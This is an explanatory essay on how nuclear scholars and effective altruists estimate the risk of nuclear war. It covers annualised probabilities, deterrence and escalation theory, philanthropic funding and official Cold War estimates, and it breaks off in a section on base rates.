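# How nuclear scholars and effective altruists estimate the risk of nuclear war

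## The two communities and the question they share

Nine states hold about 12,200 nuclear weapons and keep roughly 2,100 of them ready to launch within minutes of an order, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

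Two communities study how likely a nuclear war is. Nuclear scholars, meaning here the strategists, arms-control specialists, historians and political scientists who study nuclear weapons professionally, have worked on the subject since the 1940s. Effective altruists, who came to it much later, belong to a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good, often by quantitative comparison. The movement overlaps with the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

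The older community formed around the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces. Analysts there, including Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, worked on the theory of deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects intolerable retaliation. Their successors work in universities, think tanks, weapons laboratories, government departments and small, donor-funded groups that work on arms control. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) shows some of what they work on. The foundation gave Princeton $800,000 for technical research on arms control, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $400,000 to find out whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit, and the National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for unofficial talks with Russians.

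Most of this work doesn't require a probability of nuclear war. Someone advising on a new cruise missile needs to know whether it raises or lowers the temptation to shoot first in a crisis, and can answer that without knowing whether the yearly chance of war is 0.1% or 2%. For *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, a September 2026 paper, staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, interviewed nuclear policy experts and arrived at six steps that states without nuclear weapons could take. Choosing these steps also didn't require a probability, only a rough ranking of which options would help most.

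Effective altruists need more, because they want to compare nuclear war with pandemics, malaria and artificial intelligence and decide where the next dollar or career should go. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Rethink Priorities does research for donors and charities, Founders Pledge directs money that entrepreneurs pledge from the sale of their companies, and Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and makes grants. Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November of that year, is the movement's largest funder.

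80,000 Hours compares problems by rating each on its scale, neglectedness and solvability. To rate scale, its profile *Nuclear weapons*, written for people choosing a career, uses a 20–50% chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years. For neglectedness, it guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, then lowers this to $1 billion because most of the money goes to counter-terrorism and non-proliferation and little to preventing large wars. The profile recommends working on the problem, but ranks it below 80,000 Hours' highest priorities. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the inputs are rough, but it could not make the comparison without some probability of nuclear war.

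### What counts as a nuclear war

"The risk of nuclear war" can refer to different events. The broadest is nuclear use, which means any hostile detonation of a nuclear weapon, including a single bomb set off by terrorists. Narrower meanings include an exchange between the United States and Russia, a detonation that kills more than 1,000 people, and a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million. Some people mean a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or one that kills everybody.

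Even the word "use" causes trouble. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), an essay by a research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, follows academics in the field in keeping three verbs apart. A state can use its weapons merely by threatening with them; it detonates them in a test; it deploys them when it explodes them against an enemy. (In arms-control treaties a "deployed" warhead is something else, one that sits on a missile or at a bomber base.)

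80,000 Hours collected every estimate since 2000 that it could find and converted each to a yearly chance and a chance by 2100. Four of them appear below. Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts in 2005. Metaculus is a website where the public posts forecasts. The Existential Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

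| Event | Who estimated it | Chance per year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Lugar's experts, 2005 | 2.21% | 81.50% |
| Nuclear detonation as an act of war | Metaculus, 2024 | 0.92% | 50.24% |
| Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.54% | 33.34% |
| Nuclear exchange | Metaculus, 2024 | 0.28% | 19.11% |

The two Metaculus rows are the fairest test of how much the definition matters, since they come from one website in one year. The figure for an exchange is less than a third of the figure for a detonation, though the comparison is imperfect because one question ran to 2050 and the other to 2070. The gap between Lugar's experts and everybody else is harder to interpret, because the people and the decade changed along with the event. Definitions do not explain all the spread. A 2008 survey in the same collection put the chance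 of a nuclear war that kills a million people at 0.39% a year, which is higher than the Metaculus figure for any exchange.

Estimates are much lower for more destructive wars. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 10, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century at about 1 in 10,000. Its estimate for a nuclear war of any size is 2,000 to 5,000 times its estimate for an existential catastrophe.

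Effective altruists disagree about which event deserves attention. The Cambridge fellow wrote the 2022 essay after hearing colleagues say that small nuclear wars hardly matter to anyone concerned with the long-term future. The fellow argues that nobody knows how to keep a small nuclear war small, and that a first detonation could destroy the norm against further ones, so preventing any use of nuclear weapons should come first.

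### From a ten-year forecast to a yearly rate

Lugar asked about ten years and the tournament about eight, so a comparison needs a common unit. The usual one is the annualised probability, the constant yearly chance that would add up to the figure for the whole period. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. This has to equal 1 − P, where P is the chance over the whole period. Solving for p gives:

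p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The Lugar row is based on a 20% chance over ten years. The tenth root of 0.8 is about 0.978, so the annual probability p is about 2.2%. Dividing 20% by ten would have given 2%. The difference is small here but grows as P gets larger.

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous and independent of the years before it. Few historians of the Cold War would accept that, since October 1962 was much more dangerous than most months. The assumption does little harm when the formula converts a ten-year risk into an annual one, because the result only has to be an average. It is more likely to cause errors when the formula extends a short forecast over a long period, and 80,000 Hours warns that its own extrapolations may be too high for this reason.

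Suppose a forecaster thinks the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 4% or 0.4%. The average is 2.2%, which compounds to 81% over 75 years. But 75 years at 4% gives 95%, and 75 years at 0.4% gives 26%, so the forecaster should answer about 61%, the average of the two. Lugar asked his experts about ten years, not about 2100, so the 81.5% in the table depends a good deal on the extrapolation.

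Forecasters can start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Because there has been only one nuclear war, the estimate depends heavily on which cases they include. They can also split the event into steps and estimate a conditional probability for each, which is the chance of one event given that another has already happened. For instance, the chance of an exchange is the chance of a first detonation times the chance that the other side responds with nuclear weapons. Taken at face value, the Metaculus figures imply that about three in ten detonations would lead to an exchange.

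Some people think neither method can work here. Nuclear scholars who decline to give a number often have in mind something like Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where past experience supplies no reliable statistics. Some effective altruists agree with them. The 2022 essay calls it "virtually impossible" to give the likelihood of what would follow a first detonation, because there is almost no data and no dependable theory to base an estimate on.

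### How the communities met

Joan Rohlfing, then president of NTI, had worked on nuclear weapons for 35 years, including at the US Departments of Defense and Energy, when she addressed an effective-altruism conference in London. In *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, Rohlfing (2021) used the audience's own criteria to argue that the problem was important, neglected and tractable. She quoted Martin Hellman of Stanford, who asks whether anyone can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose risk of failure is "totally unknown". Yet in the same talk she put that risk at half a percent a year.

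She was estimating the risk of a significant nuclear exchange with lasting global consequences that could disrupt the course of civilisation. She described the figure as her considered, conservative judgement and offered no derivation. It is nearly twice the Metaculus figure for an exchange of any kind. She said the risk came to 40% over the remaining 79 years of the century, which is roughly 79 times half a percent. Compounding the annual risk gives about 33%.

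Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in turn gave a seminar at NTI, hosted by its co-chair Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary. According to Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Ord went through the history of close calls and put the chance that nuclear war and the famine after it would end humanity within a century at 1 in 1,000. This does not necessarily conflict with Rohlfing's much higher estimate of 33%, because a war can derail civilisation for generations and still leave survivors.

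Effective altruists have probably gained more specialist knowledge through hiring than through lectures. Carl Robichaud, who appeared with Rohlfing in London, ran nuclear grant-making at the Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade and now directs Longview's nuclear programme. His colleague Matthew Gentzel worked as an analyst in the US Department of Defense, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Other specialists contribute as advisers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, answered questions for the 80,000 Hours profile. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) describes a $400,000 project on how to end a nuclear war, which the organisation's staff developed with Lewis.

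### Who pays for the nuclear field

Effective altruists entered a field that was short of money. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur Foundation vice president's count that 75 American foundations made grants in international security in 1984, but only 25 did in 1994. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens, also think their own community has overestimated the danger at times, by predicting imminent catastrophe when Russia invaded Ukraine, and underestimated it at others, by treating deterrence as beyond question.

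The biggest loss was the MacArthur Foundation. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports that it spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. In 2015 its board set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. At the end of 2020 it decided to leave the field after spending a final $30 million. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw no "line of sight" to its goal. The association, which then got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, was puzzled that the board did not choose a different nuclear goal. Robichaud told the London audience that the foundation's outside evaluators had found significant impact, and that the goal was hopeless because some states will never give the material up. If he is right, the withdrawal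 is only weak evidence that nuclear grants do no good.

Estimates of how much funding was lost differ. Rohlfing put philanthropic funding at about $85 million a year before MacArthur's exit and MacArthur's share at 45%, which would leave about $47 million. 80,000 Hours, relying on Founders Pledge, reports a fall from about $50 million to $35 million. Longview Philanthropy now estimates the worldwide total at about $45 million a year, with less than half of it for work on catastrophic risk. That total would make up most of the fall 80,000 Hours reports, but none of the fall implied by Rohlfing's figures. Longview believes nobody fully replaced MacArthur.

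Effective altruists nearly stepped in earlier. The Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give about $10 million a year, and Longview had already hired Robichaud and Gentzel when FTX collapsed in 2022. Benjamin Todd writes in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that this left their programme with around $500,000 for 2023. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, having raised its bar for grants and turned towards AI safety and biosecurity. Effective altruists came to nuclear war by comparing causes, and the same method can lead them to fund other causes instead. Todd wanted other donors to help, but he did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong.

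Some funding has since returned. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor started a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). A second call for proposals closed on 29 May 2026, and decisions are likely in late autumn or winter (Global Challenges Foundation, *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*, 2026).

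Governments spend far more, and most of it goes to weapons. According to Longview Philanthropy, the United States plans to spend about $946 billion on nuclear forces over ten years, or roughly $95 billion a year, compared with about $2.3 billion a year on civilian risk reduction. Hinderstein (2025) reports for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that in March 2025 Congress moved $185 million from a non-proliferation programme to the programme that builds and maintains warheads.

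The joint fund received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.44 million to twelve projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Longview or Founders Pledge as a supporter of eleven of them, so effective-altruist donors now help fund a good deal of nuclear scholarship. None of the twelve projects has the probability of nuclear war as its stated subject. The closest are a $491,000 project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model the effects of a nuclear war, and a $680,000 project at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that will use wargames to examine how a conflict develops after a limited nuclear strike.

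## How nuclear scholars explain the path to war

A government that attacks a nuclear-armed state risks losing its own cities, so nuclear scholars have had to explain why anyone would start a nuclear war. Their explanations differ and lead to different remedies. A forecaster who splits the path to war into steps has to rely on one of these explanations, even if they don't realize it.

### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

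Analysts at RAND worked out much of the vocabulary in the 1950s. By 1956 they had assessed how badly a Soviet missile attack would damage American bases, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by scientific advisers to the US government. They used this work to distinguish a first strike, which aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces, from a second strike, the retaliation by whatever forces survive. Deterrence by assured retaliation depends only on the second strike. If a state would still have enough weapons after any attack to devastate the attacker, attacking it makes no sense, even for a state with a bigger arsenal.

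Both superpowers therefore spread their weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and long-range bombers. James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory edited a 2021 book on whether anyone can assess the risk of nuclear war. In its opening chapter, *Framing the Questions*, Scouras writes that neither side could be confident of hitting all three at once, and that strategists thought this nearly removed the temptation to strike first. On this view, anything that makes retaliation doubtful, such as more accurate missiles or a reliable way of finding submarines, increases the danger.

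It is less clear how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later recalled that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. He said that he and President Kennedy still would not consider a nuclear attack, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived to hit American cities. In *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, Scouras contrasts this with Mao Zedong, who had little confidence during the 1969 Soviet–Chinese border conflict that China's small arsenal would prevent a Soviet attack.

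In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational governments could end up in a war that neither wants because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government values peace at 0, an enemy first strike at −100 and its own first strike at −80. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting is worth −100p, so it should strike only if p is above 80%. Now suppose the enemy's missiles become easier to destroy, and the value of striking first rises to −30. The threshold falls to 30%. The enemy knows this and has more reason to strike early, which raises p. Schelling called this compounding a "multiplier".

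Surprisingly, a country can therefore become less safe when its enemy's weapons are vulnerable. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, requires both sides to have forces that can survive an attack. American arms-control advocates adopted the idea, but the National Academies committee notes that the militaries on both sides have kept trying to threaten each other's nuclear forces.

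Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that a warning system's crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one increases the other. A state that fears a first strike will probably accept more false alarms.

### Threats, ladders and the taboo

A nuclear power also has to deter attacks on its allies, which is harder than deterring attacks on itself. In a 1959 lecture that RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg observed that threats are usually somewhat implausible, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener too. Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt an American promise to answer an invasion of West Germany with nuclear strikes on Moscow, because keeping it would have put New York at risk.

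Schelling argued that a government can make a nuclear threat credible without promising to deliberately start a suicidal war. It can take a step that makes the crisis harder to control, and let the other side decide whether to keep running the risk. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Troops stationed on a border work this way. Schelling thought it a mistake to ask whether such a trip wire "works", since it creates a range of probabilities. The danger rises when both sides try to win by showing more tolerance for risk, and falls when one of them has an acceptable way to back down. This argument is in tension with his 1958 paper, which treats the risk of losing control as a defect to remove rather than as the source of a threat's credibility.

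Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, thought leaders had more control over escalation. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor political crisis to an uncontrolled war in which both sides fire everything they have. Many of the rungs come after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kahn thought leaders could stop on any of them, and that a side with an advantage on the next rung could use that advantage to press for concessions. He thought the danger was that leaders would have no options between surrender and all-out war, or that the two sides would disagree about where the rungs are.

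The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, though none of its opponents on the battlefield had any. Deterrence is a poor explanation for this restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that officials had come to regard nuclear use as illegitimate, and that this restrained them even where retaliation was unlikely. Casual nuclear threats and talk of "usable" weapons weaken the taboo, and public condemnation strengthens it.

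Schelling came to a similar view late in life. Scouras quotes his 2005 Nobel lecture, in which he called the tradition of non-use "an asset to be treasured" and warned that it may not survive. Scouras adds that nobody knows how much of the tradition is due to wise policy and how much to good luck. This is a serious problem for anyone using the years since 1945 as a base rate, because eighty years without nuclear use are much more reassuring if a strong norm produced them than if luck did.

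It is also uncertain how much the taboo would restrain a state after an enemy had broken it. In 2024 James Acton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment discussed hypothetical crises with groups of nuclear specialists and forecasters. Carnegie's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that participants generally expected the taboo to have little influence on an American decision about whether to retaliate.

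### Wars that nobody chooses

In all these accounts, leaders decide what happens, even if they decide badly or leave part of it to chance. Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this missed the most likely route. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he argued that a large conventional war would push leaders towards decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". The article is about NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet navy kept many of its ballistic-missile submarines. A Western fleet hunting Soviet attack submarines there would also have threatened the submarines that Moscow relied on for retaliation, whatever Western leaders intended. In his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen describes this kind of pressure as a normal part of conventional war on land, at sea and in the air, not an accident.

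Robert Jervis of Columbia University used a broader definition, calling a war inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values. This includes a war that begins with a deliberate order, as long as fear or a misunderstanding led to the order.

Acton, a physicist by training who helps direct Carnegie's nuclear programme, updated Posen's argument. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) examines the radars, satellites, command posts and communication links that armed forces need to gather information and give orders. Many of these now serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy who wants to win a conventional battle has good reason to attack them, but doing so also weakens the other side's control over its nuclear weapons. Acton calls these "incidental attacks". The United States has also cut back on spare systems since the Cold War to save money,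 so each loss matters more.

New conventional weapons can make this worse indirectly. Russian early-warning satellites have probably played little part in conventional war, because they watch for ballistic missiles. If the United States deploys long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, those satellites will be the best way to detect their launch, which will give American commanders a new reason to attack the satellites. Acton thinks the cheapest remedy is to make officers on all sides aware of the problem. Sturdier communications would also help, as would war plans that rely less on attacking command systems.

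### A conventional war in the Baltic

A hypothetical crisis shows how much these accounts differ. Suppose that Russia invades one of the Baltic states, all NATO members. NATO has few troops there and plans to send reinforcements quickly. Acton expects that the United States would strike deep inside Russia to gain time, and that its targets would include command systems. Suppose the strikes destroy a communications centre and disable part of the Russian early-warning network. Russian leaders then have to work out what NATO is doing.

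Someone who trusts assured retaliation would expect no nuclear response, because Russia still has submarines at sea and mobile missiles on land. It can retaliate tomorrow as well as today, so it gains nothing by firing now. Schelling's 1958 argument makes this less comforting, because Russia's restraint depends on what its leaders believe. If they think they might not see an attack coming, or might be unable to order a response, waiting will look worse. American leaders who realise this also have more to fear.

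Suppose that Russia then disperses its mobile missiles and sends more submarines to sea. Schelling's later work suggests that Russia is bargaining by raising the danger for everybody and inviting NATO to stop. Kahn would see a step up the escalation ladder, which NATO can choose whether to match. On Posen's and Acton's accounts, the Russian general staff might only be protecting forces that it believes are under attack, while officials in Washington see the same movements as preparations for a launch. *On The Radar*, a study of systems that support decision-makers in crises, describes the reverse problem, in which an adversary struggles to read American intentions because the same American systems serve both conventional and nuclear war.

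Acton describes three ways this could lead to a nuclear launch. Russian leaders could fear losing their weapons unless they use them. They could mistake a conventional strike on a radar for the start of a nuclear attack. Or one side, with its command systems failing, could fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act while it still can.

The accounts lead to opposite advice. If Russia is bargaining, a NATO pause could reward the threat and encourage another. If Russia is frightened, NATO should stop hitting command systems at once, even though this gives Russian troops more time before reinforcements arrive. NATO would have to choose between them with poor information. Acton would prefer to avoid the choice by stationing more conventional forces in the region beforehand, although he concedes that Russia would find this provocative.

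Three Russian specialists, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, argue in *Entanglement* that even a local conflict could grow quickly and unintentionally into a global nuclear war. They think politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, expect escalation to be deliberate and so underestimate this danger. An officer with that expectation will probably assume that NATO hit the radar on purpose. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a Dutch study of Russia–NATO scenarios by HCSS, adds that unintentional escalation could equally begin on the NATO side.

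Participants in the Carnegie discussions thought that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, its first use would most likely be a test or demonstration, such as a single detonation over the sea. They generally doubted that the United States would respond to this with a nuclear weapon, but disagreed about almost everything that might happen afterward.

### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

The oldest argument that a nuclear war could stay limited came from Brodie's *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND study from the 1960s. Brodie held that American superiority grew as a conflict escalated, so Soviet leaders would have every reason to stop at or below the lowest nuclear level. He thought local nuclear-armed forces in Europe could deter an invasion at least as well as the threat to destroy Soviet cities. He also thought Americans could throw away their advantage by showing too much fear of using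 nuclear weapons. The argument depends on that advantage, which the Soviet Union had largely removed by the 1970s.

A better version doesn't depend on superiority. After the first few detonations, both sides still have their cities, and each can still destroy the other's. A large attack would remove the other side's only reason for restraint. Both governments therefore have more reason to stop than at any earlier point in their history, and they can signal that they want to stop by hitting only military targets far from cities. People who hold this view also think that limited options prevent war, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat that would not be suicidal to carry out. President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 called for such flexible options at the end of the 1970s, and planners developed them further in the 1980s.

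In 2022 J. Peter Scoblic, a former deputy staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, criticised a forecast that treated control of escalation as likely. Scoblic points out that American and Russian plans both allow attacks on political leaders and command centres, many of which are in capital cities. An attacker may regard such a strike as limited, but the people attacked probably won't. Their leaders would be angry and have only minutes to decide how to respond. Scoblic quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the command's annual exercise "ends with global nuclear war."

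I would not put much weight on exercises.

Planners of an exercise for the forces that would fight a global nuclear war have an obvious reason to make the scenario reach one. More generally, the National Academies committee says in its chapter on evidence that war games can show how a decision to use nuclear weapons might come about, but not how probable it is, because each game usually follows one sequence of choices out of many. Those who believe a nuclear war can be controlled have no better evidence, since no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought one.

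Few sceptics of escalation control deny that both governments would want to stop. Their strongest argument is that leaders can stop only if they know what has happened, can talk to each other and can still give orders, and that the strikes on command systems Acton describes would damage all three abilities before the first nuclear detonation. If this is the main disagreement, communications that can survive an attack are worth funding on either view, while new low-yield weapons are worth funding only for someone who already believes escalation can be controlled. Eighty years of scholarship do not support a forecast that puts the chance of further escalation close to 0% or 100%.

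### Why many specialists give no number

In March 2022, specialists told Fortune (2022) that nobody could calculate the odds of a nuclear war over Ukraine. In the same article, an analyst at the Arms Control Association called the likelihood of Russia using nuclear weapons "low". That is also a probability estimate, but a vague one. A reader could take it to mean 10% or one in a million, and no later event would show that the analyst was wrong.

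Acton gave a more careful reason for refusing in a 2023 essay for Metaculus, where he compared forecasting nuclear use to forecasting a modern presidential election from results before 1804, when the United States changed its electoral system. The only nuclear war took place when Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, and very few later crises came close to nuclear war. Acton called this Knightian uncertainty. He preferred to look for policies that would reduce the risk, without estimating how much they would reduce it.

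The war in Ukraine convinced Acton that estimating the risk of nuclear war is worthwhile, though he still thinks it is hard. American officials were already limiting their help to Ukraine because they feared escalation, so they were implicitly relying on some probability. Acton gives the example of a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. Supplying weapons for it could be reasonable if the chance of Russian nuclear use were 0.01%, but would be much harder to defend at 10%. He therefore argues that the absolute level of risk matters, not only how much it changes. He remains doubtful about estimates that cover the next 50 years, because even the main danger in Ukraine shifted within months.

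The National Academies committee put more weight on changes in risk. It concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, that analysts often have only expert judgement, and that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones. Relative risks are enough for choosing between two ways to protect a command system, but effective altruists also need absolute risks to compare causes. Halving a yearly risk of 1% prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as halving a yearly risk of 0.01%, if the wars are equally bad.

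Scouras's book compares four ways of estimating the likelihood of nuclear war. Historical case studies show how nuclear weapons were nearly used, often by routes nobody had foreseen, but historians disagree about the close calls, and the future may not resemble them. Formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or other judgements from experts, can reduce some biases but can't provide knowledge the experts don't have. Scouras also objects to asking one person about the whole problem, because no expert knows enough about Russian politics, warning radars and Pakistani doctrine to answer well.

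The third method, probabilistic risk assessment, multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Engineers have used it successfully on nuclear reactors and the space shuttle. Scouras finds it much less mature for problems in which people adapt to each other, and nobody can list all the paths to disaster in advance. He still values listing paths because it shows specialists where they disagree, even if they never estimate the probabilities. Martin Hellman, who wrote the chapter on this method, is more hopeful and argues that an estimate within one or two orders of magnitude would be useful. The fourth, complex systems theory, treats deterrence as a system whose failures may not be visible in any single part. Apparently nobody has built a model of deterrence detailed enough to test this theory.

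None of the four methods is good enough alone, and Scouras wants several independent teams to combine them. He guesses that a thorough assessment would cost $10 million. He would find it useful even to learn that experts are very uncertain, because that would undermine the common assumption that the risk is low. No one has done such an assessment, partly because no federal agency is responsible for estimating the overall risk and political leaders tend to trust their own intuition.

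Scouras also objects to multiplying likelihood by consequences, as effective altruists routinely do. He thinks the product hides the difference between a likely small attack and an unlikely catastrophe, which call for different policies. This is a good reason to report both figures, but a weaker reason never to multiply them, because someone with a fixed budget still has to compare the two risks.

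### The official estimates

Some official bodies did give numbers during the Cold War. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, a 2022 compilation signed only "ajj", gives page references for them. The first comes from an article on war-damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist. Most of the others appear in Jack Greene's *The Case for Civil Defense*, a 1972 report for the Office of Civil Defense. Greene's figures for the Joint Chiefs of Staff come from a study called PONAST II. The last is from CPG 1-101, a civil-preparedness guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

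| Who gave the estimate | Date | Chance of nuclear war per year | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer at RAND | 1953 | 10% | Article on war-damage insurance, p. 150 |
| RAND consensus | Early 1960s | 1% | Greene, pp. 95–99 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1970 | 0.5% (median), 1% (mean) | PONAST II, in Greene, pp. 95–99 |
| Office of Civil Defense | 1970 | 1% (median), 2% (mean) | Greene, pp. 95–99 |
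| FEMA | 1983 | 0.1% or less | CPG 1-101, pp. 37–39 |

The estimates fall by a factor of 100 in thirty years, but they are poor evidence that the danger fell. FEMA's figure, the lowest, dates from 1983, the year Soviet forces shot down a civilian airliner. The National Academies committee describes rising fear of nuclear war at that time, both in government and among the public. The highest figure comes from an economist's journal article and is not strictly an official estimate. In both 1970 polls the mean is twice the median, so a few respondents must have given much higher answers than the rest. Greene was also arguing for civil defence, and a higher risk of war strengthens that argument.

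The compiler adds an estimate based on President Kennedy's statement, after the Cuban missile crisis, that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Spreading a one-in-three chance over the 38 years from 1953 to 1991 gives about 1.05% a year, assuming the rest of the Cold War carried no risk. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sat in the same meetings but later put the chance of nuclear war in the crisis at no more than 1 in 100. That gives about 0.03% a year, which is lower by a factor of about 40.

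The compiler credits the US Coast Guard with a more recent estimate of 0.24% a year for an attack by another state, but calculated that figure from the Coast Guard's other numbers. The Coast Guard had scored the risk of such an attack at 1,647 on an index and the smuggling of a weapon of mass destruction at 34,220, with similar consequences for both, and gave smuggling a 5% yearly chance. The compiler divided the first score by the second and multiplied by 5%, so the result depends on the smuggling estimate.

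The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. This conditional estimate was never tested, because Russia withdrew from the city before its troops were surrounded.

After its 2023 report, the National Academies committee held classified meetings over seven months. It found few attempts inside the US government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war, according to *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). The main exception is a Strategic Command tool for assessing the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts update it daily, and officers briefed the president on it at least twice early in the Ukraine war. The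 tool is qualitative, and its terms of reference leave out minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent launches, which include the routes to nuclear war that most worry Posen and Acton.

### The danger in 2025 and 2026

Specialists who avoid numbers are often willing to say which way the risk is moving. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* finds that new military doctrines and technologies are making escalation to nuclear use more likely once a conflict has begun. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment saw a realistic possibility of a major conventional war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Early that year Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, explained American caution in Ukraine by saying that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious.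 In 2023 the National Academies committee could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but it found that the uncertainty had grown with new technology and more nuclear rivals.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Scoblic argued in 2022 that the loss of earlier treaties had made the nuclear balance less stable, because those treaties had made each side's forces more visible and predictable. Some of the visibility that New START provided was lost before it expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

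Whether larger arsenals would add to the danger depends on how the two countries enlarge them. Schelling noticed that the possibility of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles. Suppose each missile carries one warhead with a 50% chance of destroying an enemy missile. If both sides have 20 missiles, a first strike leaves about 10 for retaliation. If both have 200, it leaves about 100, so the larger arsenals are more stable. But if each of the 200 missiles carries three warheads, the attacker can aim three at every target, and only about one missile in eight survives, leaving 25.

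Loading more warheads onto existing missiles is the quickest way to expand an arsenal, and by this reasoning it is also the most dangerous. The United States decided in 2010 to keep a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, but Russia did not do the same. Submarines at sea reduce the danger because an attacker cannot easily find them.

The warhead count matters less to Acton than what the next treaty might have covered. He had proposed bringing long-range hypersonic gliders under the limits of a future agreement between the United States and Russia, to keep their numbers down and make their deployment easier to observe. That can't happen without a successor to New START. He always thought that steps a country can take alone were more promising, and countries can still take those.

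## Estimates from past wars, near misses and failure models

The simplest way to estimate the annual chance of nuclear war is to divide the number of past nuclear wars by the number of years nuclear weapons have existed. Rethink Priorities (2019) counted one nuclear war in 74 years, which gives a base rate of about 1.4% a year. Extending the count to 2026 gives 1.2%. One event is weak evidence about any rate, even if the rate is constant. The 90% confidence interval for one war in 74 years runs from about 0.07% to 6.4% a year.

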